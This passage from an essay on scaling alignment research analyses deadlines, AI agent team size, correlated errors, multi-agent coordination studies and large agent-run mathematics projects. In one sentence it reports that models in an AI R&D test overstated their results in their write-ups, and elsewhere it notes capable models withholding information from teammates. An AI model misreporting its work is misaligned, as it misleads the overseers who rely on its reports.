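A better measure would be how often one group uses another's methods or results, and how much time this saves. A funder could also choose some pairs of leads at random, offer them money to spend six months together, and later compare them with the pairs it didn't choose. The results would still be hard to interpret for conceptual work, because someone would have to judge which pairs had made more progress.

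### What "late" means in alignment

The manager of a late software project can postpone the deadline as a last resort, but alignment researchers didn't set their deadline and don't know when it is.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a simple model of Carlsmith's in which safety research extends the range of AI capabilities that developers can handle safely, while AI research in general pushes forward the frontier of what systems can do. Alignment is late if the frontier moves beyond the safe range. Safety research can therefore fall behind even if the field does more and better work every year, and it can catch up without hiring anyone if AI development slows down. The paper argues that a race between developers leaves less time for safety research at every level of capability and draws people and computing power away from it.

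With a deadline of this kind, the chance of having a solution in time matters more than the average time to a solution. The next table gives that chance for the same four kinds of path, with deadlines 5 and 12 years away.

| How long a path takes | 4 paths, 5 years | 20 paths, 5 years | 4 paths, 12 years | 20 paths, 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 30 years | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 years, plus a random time averaging 20 | 0% | 0% | 33% | 86% |
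| Three steps in a row, each random and averaging 10 | 6% | 25% | 40% | 92% |
| One random time averaging 30 | 49% | 96% | 80% | over 99% |

Someone who believes the bottom row should recruit leads as fast as possible, because with a five-year deadline, increasing the number of leads from four to twenty raises the chance of success more than seven extra years would. If each path has three steps, the extra years help more than the extra leads. If each path takes at least ten years, recruiting does not raise the chance of success within five years. People who disagree about whether to expand the field may therefore agree about stacking but disagree about how early a lucky researcher could succeed.

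New researchers may also bring the deadline forward. *What just happened?*, an essay on the past decade of AI, argues that alignment researchers played a major part in making AI systems more capable, and that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning. Suppose each path takes at least ten years and the deadline is 12 years away. Going from four leads to twenty raises the chance of success from 33% to 86%. If the new leads' work also brings the deadline forward by a year, the chance is 63%, so hiring them is still worthwhile. If it brings the deadline forward by two years, the chance is zero, even if the new leads don't slow down anyone else's research.

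## AI agents as additional researchers

Team size is much easier to vary with AI agents than with people, because a researcher can give the same task to one agent, then to three, then to nine. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a search engine or a code editor. Copies of one model start with the same knowledge, so a large team doesn't have weaker members than a small one. Agents also don't choose to join projects that are already going well, as open-source volunteers do. The researcher can also keep the budget constant, usually measuring it in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

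Brooks asked what happens when a manager pays for extra people, but most experiments with agents hold the total budget constant, so a team of ten shares the tokens that one agent would otherwise have to itself. This tests Brooks's point that people and months aren't interchangeable. However, a team that does worse than one agent on the same budget could still be worth having for someone who needs an answer by tomorrow and is willing to pay for ten full budgets.

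### What changes when the newcomers are copies

AI agents need very little training to join a project. In the break-even rule, T > r(1 + m), r is weeks or months for a person, while an agent can read a project's notes and code in minutes. If the notes are good, the agent also takes up hardly any of a colleague's time, so a project being late is a poor reason by itself not to add one.

But an agent may have to learn the same project many times, because a model can take only a limited amount of text into account at once (its context window). In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler from scratch. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, or about 125 per agent, they produced 100,000 lines of code that can build the Linux operating system, at a cost of $20,000. If every session began without any memory of the last, the project had about 2,000 very short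 ramp-ups instead of 16 long ones.

Agents still have to write and read messages, and *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) models this overhead. A coordinator with a context window of a million tokens can read at most 100 tokens, or about 75 words, from each of 10,000 agents. Adding layers of coordinators avoids that limit, but each layer can lose information. In the model's simplest case, agents report yes or no in groups of three, and each layer passes on the majority view. Voting strengthens weak evidence if transmission errors flip fewer than one report in six, but above that rate the evidence weakens with each layer until the result is no better than chance. Liu and colleagues tested their theory only in simulations built on the same assumptions.

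Shared mistakes are probably a bigger problem for copies of an AI agent than for people. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr, because all the Einsteins would have had the same biases. He expects developers to learn to train agents that differ from each other more than people do, but today's copies differ much less than people do.

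### Dividing a fixed budget

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest of which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team. In one, the agents had no contact and the system joined their outputs. In the others, they debated each other, reported to a coordinator, or did both.

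The table gives average success rates, with the best and worst kind of team for each set of tasks.

| Tasks | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office work with many tools | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

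Teams did much better than a lone agent only on financial analysis, where the work divides naturally. One agent could study regulatory news, another a company's filings and a third its operations, and a coordinator combined what they found. In Minecraft, each step depends on the last. To make a stone wall, a lone agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents and spent its budget on messages about the job, although looking up the recipe was instant and every agent could already see the inventory.

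Communication grew quickly with team size. A lone agent took about 7 turns of reasoning per task, a team with a coordinator took 28, and a team with both a coordinator and debate took 44. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve in which total turns rise roughly as the number of agents to the power 1.7. The power would be 1 if agents never interacted and 2 if every pair communicated, as Brooks assumed. On this curve, a team of ten needs more than six times as many turns as a team of three, but this is an extrapolation because teams in the main experiment had at most four agents.

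Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro were also tested in teams of 3, 5, 7 and 9 agents. Both improved at first as the teams grew. Flash performed best with seven agents and worse with nine. Pro peaked with fewer than seven when the agents debated, and its gains shrank beyond five agents when they had a coordinator.

These peaks look like Brooks's upward-turning curve, but the budgets were tiny. The average trial in the main experiment had 4,800 tokens for reasoning. If the same budget applied here, each of nine agents had about 530 tokens, or some 400 words, to understand its task, do it and report back. Almost any team would struggle under that limit. The results are therefore good evidence that splitting a small job wastes effort, but not of how many agents a large research project could use.

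Kim and colleagues also proposed a rule of thumb that extra agents are unlikely to help once a lone agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. The rule correctly predicted the effect of a team in 15 of the 16 cases (94%) they used to check it. It is loose, though. In the first table, a lone agent's success rate is above the threshold on office work, where the best team still gained slightly, and well below it on command-line tasks, where teams gained almost nothing. The statistical term behind the threshold was also no longer significant after the analysis accounted for having only six sets of tasks. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, calls the threshold a practical selection rule and not a universal principle. How well a task divides seems to explain more than how hard it is, since the financial and Minecraft tasks had similar scores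 on the study's measure of difficulty.

### How many independent opinions a team has

Agents can also work in parallel without dividing anything, by all attempting the same question. The benefit then depends on how often they make the same mistakes. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured this with a standard correction from survey statistics. If N agents answer a question and ρ is the correlation between any two of them, they are worth

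N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent agents. With ρ at 0.1, thirty agents are worth 7.7. With ρ at 0.5, they are worth 1.9, and a million would still be worth only 2.

Correlation might fall as a team grows, so Bertalanič and Fortuna modeled it as ρ = cN^(−β), where N is the team size, and estimated c and β from experiments. If β is zero, the effective size cannot exceed 1/c. If β is between zero and one, the effective size keeps growing, but more slowly than the team.

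The experiments tested teams of 1 to 30 agents on two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions and one set of arithmetic word problems. Most of the agents were copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Each agent answered once alone, then revised its answer twice after seeing the other agents' answers. The ceilings, calculated from the fitted values of c, were very low.

| Team that debates | Academic questions | Word problems | Graduate science |
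|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of a small model (7 billion parameters) | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Copies of a larger model (32 billion) | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Mix of three small models | 1.9 | 2.9 | 1.8 |

Debate itself caused some of the agreement. On the word problems, thirty agents who reconsidered their own answers without seeing anyone else's were equivalent to about six independent agents, while thirty who debated were equivalent to 1.8. The effect of debate on agreement depended roughly on the number of colleagues each agent consulted multiplied by the number of rounds, so consulting four colleagues once had about the same effect as consulting one colleague four times.

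Accuracy on the word problems rose from 10% to between 26% and 28% whether or not the agents saw each other's work, so the gain came from taking a second look rather than from debate. The debating teams used 10 to 45 times as many input tokens for each effective agent.

A low effective size isn't always bad, however, because the measure counts agreement as redundancy even when all the agents are right. One small model with extended reasoning got 87% of the academic questions right on its own, and its copies agreed almost perfectly. Adding copies of that model wastes money, but mainly because there are few errors left to fix. The worry is the remaining 13%, where all the copies will probably be wrong together and a vote will not reveal the error.

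This correlation matters a lot when only one of several paths has to succeed. Twenty copies of one model may all choose the same path, in which case the first to finish is barely faster than a single agent would be. Mixing models helps, but even the mixed teams never reached the equivalent of three independent agents.

### Tokens per agent

Wu, Liang and Hu (November 2026) varied team size much more widely, from 1 to 32 agents, in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*. The teams built eight web applications, such as a shop and a library system, using one model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Tokens per agent fell as teams grew to about eight agents, then rose. Wu, Liang and Hu call eight the efficient size.

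That conclusion doesn't follow, because total token use rose throughout. Suppose one agent builds an application with 100,000 tokens, and eight agents build the same application with 400,000. Tokens per agent have halved, but the application takes four times as many tokens to build. An agent that joined and did nothing would also lower the average. Finding the best team size would require knowing how good the applications were or how soon they were ready, and the experiment didn't measure either by team size.

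A second experiment, more informative about structure, organised agents like the surgical team that Brooks borrowed from Mills, with specialists who mostly talk to one coordinator. On five applications, this team completed 86% of the required features, against 82% for Claude Code, an ordinary coding agent. With so few applications, that difference could easily be chance. The team used about the same number of tokens as Claude Code and took a third longer.

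### Whether stronger models work better together

Stronger models did better work in these experiments, but they didn't benefit more from extra agents. In Kim and colleagues' tests, more capable models scored higher in every kind of team, but the stronger of the two Gemini models did best with a smaller team than the weaker one. The larger Qwen model had lower ceilings than the small one on all three sets of questions. Wu, Liang and Hu didn't compare models of different strength in their team-size test.

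Part of the reason is that a strong agent leaves less for others to add. It may also share less. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight models that were told to maximise the group's revenue and lost nothing by helping each other. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by it. Small incentives to share helped these models, and explicit communication rules roughly doubled the results of models that had tried to cooperate but done so badly.

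Two coding agents together performed worse than one, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026). *The Cost of Coordination* tested pairs of GPT-4o agents on puzzles that require a sudden insight, a task closer to research than most benchmarks. The pairs asked questions across more categories than agents working alone but solved fewer puzzles.

All of these models are much weaker than the best ones of late 2026. Newer models have also had more training to work in teams, and developers have built better tools to coordinate them, so the older results may no longer hold. The most impressive recent evidence comes from mathematics.

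### Thousands of agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a group of about 10,000 agents proved that they do when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The proof took 88 hours, and a version that a computer can check took another 17.

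The agents cannot all have talked to one another. Ten thousand agents form about 50 million pairs, but all the agents working on the problem sent only 2.7 million messages. Unless many messages went to several agents at once, no more than about one pair in 18 communicated. On average, an agent wrote around 48,000 tokens for every message it sent, so most of its effort went into its own work. Each agent also had far more tokens to work with than those in the controlled experiments, up to about 13 million instead of a few hundred or a few thousand.

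People did some of the coordinating. OpenAI's staff gave separate groups of agents different versions of the problem, two asking for a proof and two asking for a disproof, and encouraged the groups to try different approaches. The staff later used a coding tool to collect the most useful ideas from each group and shared them with the others. This arrangement kept the groups from converging too early, which was a sensible precaution given how debate affected the Qwen agents.

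Nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations, a related problem that ignores the fluid's internal friction. When they solved it, OpenAI moved agents from other famous problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. If the Euler group started when the others did, the larger effort then had less than two days left. Without the Euler result, putting more agents on Navier–Stokes in the first two days might have achieved little.

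The amount of direction the agents needed is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI took up a method he was developing with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Scientific American reported that OpenAI says its solution of the Euler problem used totally different means, but that its solution for Navier–Stokes followed a method similar to the pair's. OpenAI denies that its staff or agents saw the pair's work. If a hint reached the agents, they still had to turn it into a proof, but some of the work that is hardest to divide would already have been done.

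### Dividing a known proof

Two other projects started from proofs that people had already written. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is more than 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, dozens of agents spent 11 days rewriting the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. They wrote 13 million lines and proved about 30,000 smaller theorems. Mathematicians had expected the job to take years.

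The first attempts failed. The agents had some early success, but then they lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. Their work from these attempts makes up only about 7% of the substantial lines in the final proof.

The agents succeeded after Tianyi Peng, the researcher running the project, moved them to a platform he had helped design. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026) describes how the platform lets many people's agents work on one proof, without requiring contributors to understand the mathematics. The platform keeps a map of which theorems depend on which others, and agents use it to choose what to prove next. It stores each theorem's statement separately from its proof, with a plain-language description so that other agents can find and reuse the theorem.

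This is very close to what Parnas recommended for software. A theorem's statement is an interface, because an agent can use the theorem without knowing how it was proved. If another agent finds a shorter proof, nothing else has to change. Agents can also see from the map what remains to be done, without asking each other, and can check immediately in Lean whether a piece fits. Peng only had to give occasional instructions, such as to prioritize one theorem.

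The agents failed under one arrangement and succeeded under another, so this is better evidence about organisation than most success stories. The comparison wasn't controlled, though, because the second attempt could build on the first. Peng also had a reason to want his own platform to work.

In October 2026 the company Axiom Math reported an even larger job in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*. Dozens of agents, directed by its staff, took 24 days to produce a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of about 15,000 pages. The agents found errors, most of them minor, in the published arguments. Formalizing even a known proof can therefore involve some unplanned work, but when an agent finds a gap, the statement it has to prove is still exactly specified.

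### Research without a ready-made test

Agents have also done well in alignment research where someone else had defined the problem. In Anthropic's study *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, agents worked on ten faults, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. They reduced all ten in small open models, and their best methods beat ideas collected from 28 experienced researchers. The agents had to find the methods themselves, but they could use benchmarks to check whether a method worked.

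AI agents did much worse when they had to come up with an important new idea. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested whether two models could invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method.

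In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions that people had already studied in unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to give a failure rate, though they fit Africa's view that technical execution is no longer the scarce part of research.

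Judging which research is worth doing may be harder still. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton showed models 92 pairs of proposals for safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing on 92 pairs would score 60% or more about one time in thirty, so even the best model was only slightly better than chance. In a rerun in November, Sarah Wang found that two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra below it.

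Poor judgement limits the gains from running more agents. Suppose agents write 16 proposals and a judge compares them in a knockout tournament. The best proposal has to win four comparisons. A judge who is right 60% of the time has a 13% chance (0.6⁴) of picking it, and one who is right 77% of the time has a 35% chance. Picking at random gives a 6% chance. Doubling the number of proposals adds another round in which the judge could eliminate the best one.

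### People who direct agents

As long as people have to make these judgements, they are part of the team too. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models how their work grows with the size of a task. The results come from simulations based on the model's assumptions, and Liang didn't measure any real teams.

Liang treats a task as a long series of decisions. Agents can make the routine ones, but a person has to specify the novel ones, check the output and correct errors. In one example, 30% of the decisions are novel and specifying each one takes one unit of effort. People spend an average of 0.84 units per decision with ordinary agents and 0.36 with much more capable ones. Better agents can remove nearly all of the checking and correcting in this model, but people still have to spend an average of 0.30 units per decision telling the agents what is wanted.

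If a task involves any novel decisions, doubling its size therefore doubles the human effort it takes, however good the agents are. Liang names several ways this could be wrong. One general instruction might settle many later decisions. Agents might also learn during a task and gradually take over decisions that were novel at the start, which would weaken the conclusion most.

The model also implies that the best number of people falls as agents improve, because people who produce more have more to coordinate. The formula used earlier for a team whose members discuss each interface once gives a similar result. Suppose agents make the work in the earlier example four times as fast, cutting it from 100 person-months to 25, but the discussions take as long as before. The best team then shrinks from 20 people to 10, and the project takes just under five months instead of just under 10, which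 is only about twice as fast.

### Specification, checking or ability

The next table sets the cases side by side.

| Task | Was the route known? | What showed success? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | Largely | Whether it could build Linux | Working compiler |
| Fermat and finite simple groups | Yes | Computer check of every step | Complete proofs |
| Navier–Stokes | No | Computer check of every step | Proof |
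| Ten alignment faults | No | Benchmarks | Better than 28 researchers' ideas |
| New training method | No | Gain in training | 15% and 2% of the human gain |
| Two unpublished questions | No | The original researchers' judgement | Both rejected |
| Comparing safety proposals | No | Agreement with experts | 60% at best |

A clear specification helps, but it can't fully explain why agents succeed on some tasks and not others. The goal of Epoch AI's test was as clear as that of the alignment study, and the agents still fell far short. Agents also don't need a known method to succeed, because nobody could have given the Navier–Stokes agents a plan of the proof.

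Differences in ability explain some of the contrast. OpenAI used an internal model that it describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, while Epoch AI tested models that were already a generation old. But models of similar ability also got very different results on the two tasks. The model that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem was roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, a close relative of the Claude Fable 5 that scored 2% on Epoch AI's test. And if general ability were all that mattered, the newer models should have improved on TASTE.

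How quickly and reliably each piece of work can be checked on its own seems to matter most. Lean can check each small theorem separately, within seconds or minutes, and a proof that passes is correct. An agent can therefore build on a stranger's work without trusting the stranger. Testing a new training method takes a costly experiment, and a disappointing result doesn't show which part of the idea was wrong. Until the experiment is finished, other agents can't safely build on half of the method. The benchmarks for the ten alignment faults fall between these two cases. A method could score well on them and still fail to make a model more honest in situations they don't cover.

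This explanation is tentative because the cases differ in too many ways. The mathematics projects had very large budgets, and companies are more likely to publish successes than failures. OpenAI's agents also worked on the other open Millennium problems, but the company announced no solution to any of them.

None of these cases varied the size of the team on a single problem, either. OpenAI used about 100 agents for Euler and 10,000 for Navier–Stokes, but Navier–Stokes is the harder problem, so the comparison doesn't show how much the additional 9,900 agents contributed. With a thousand agents, Navier–Stokes might have taken 90 hours or 900. Trammell's proposed experiment, in which increasingly large groups of agents work on one well-defined problem, would measure the effect of team size for work that can be scored automatically. For conceptual research, the same comparison would need expert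 judges who don't know how many agents produced each result, and someone would have to pay for a great deal of their time.
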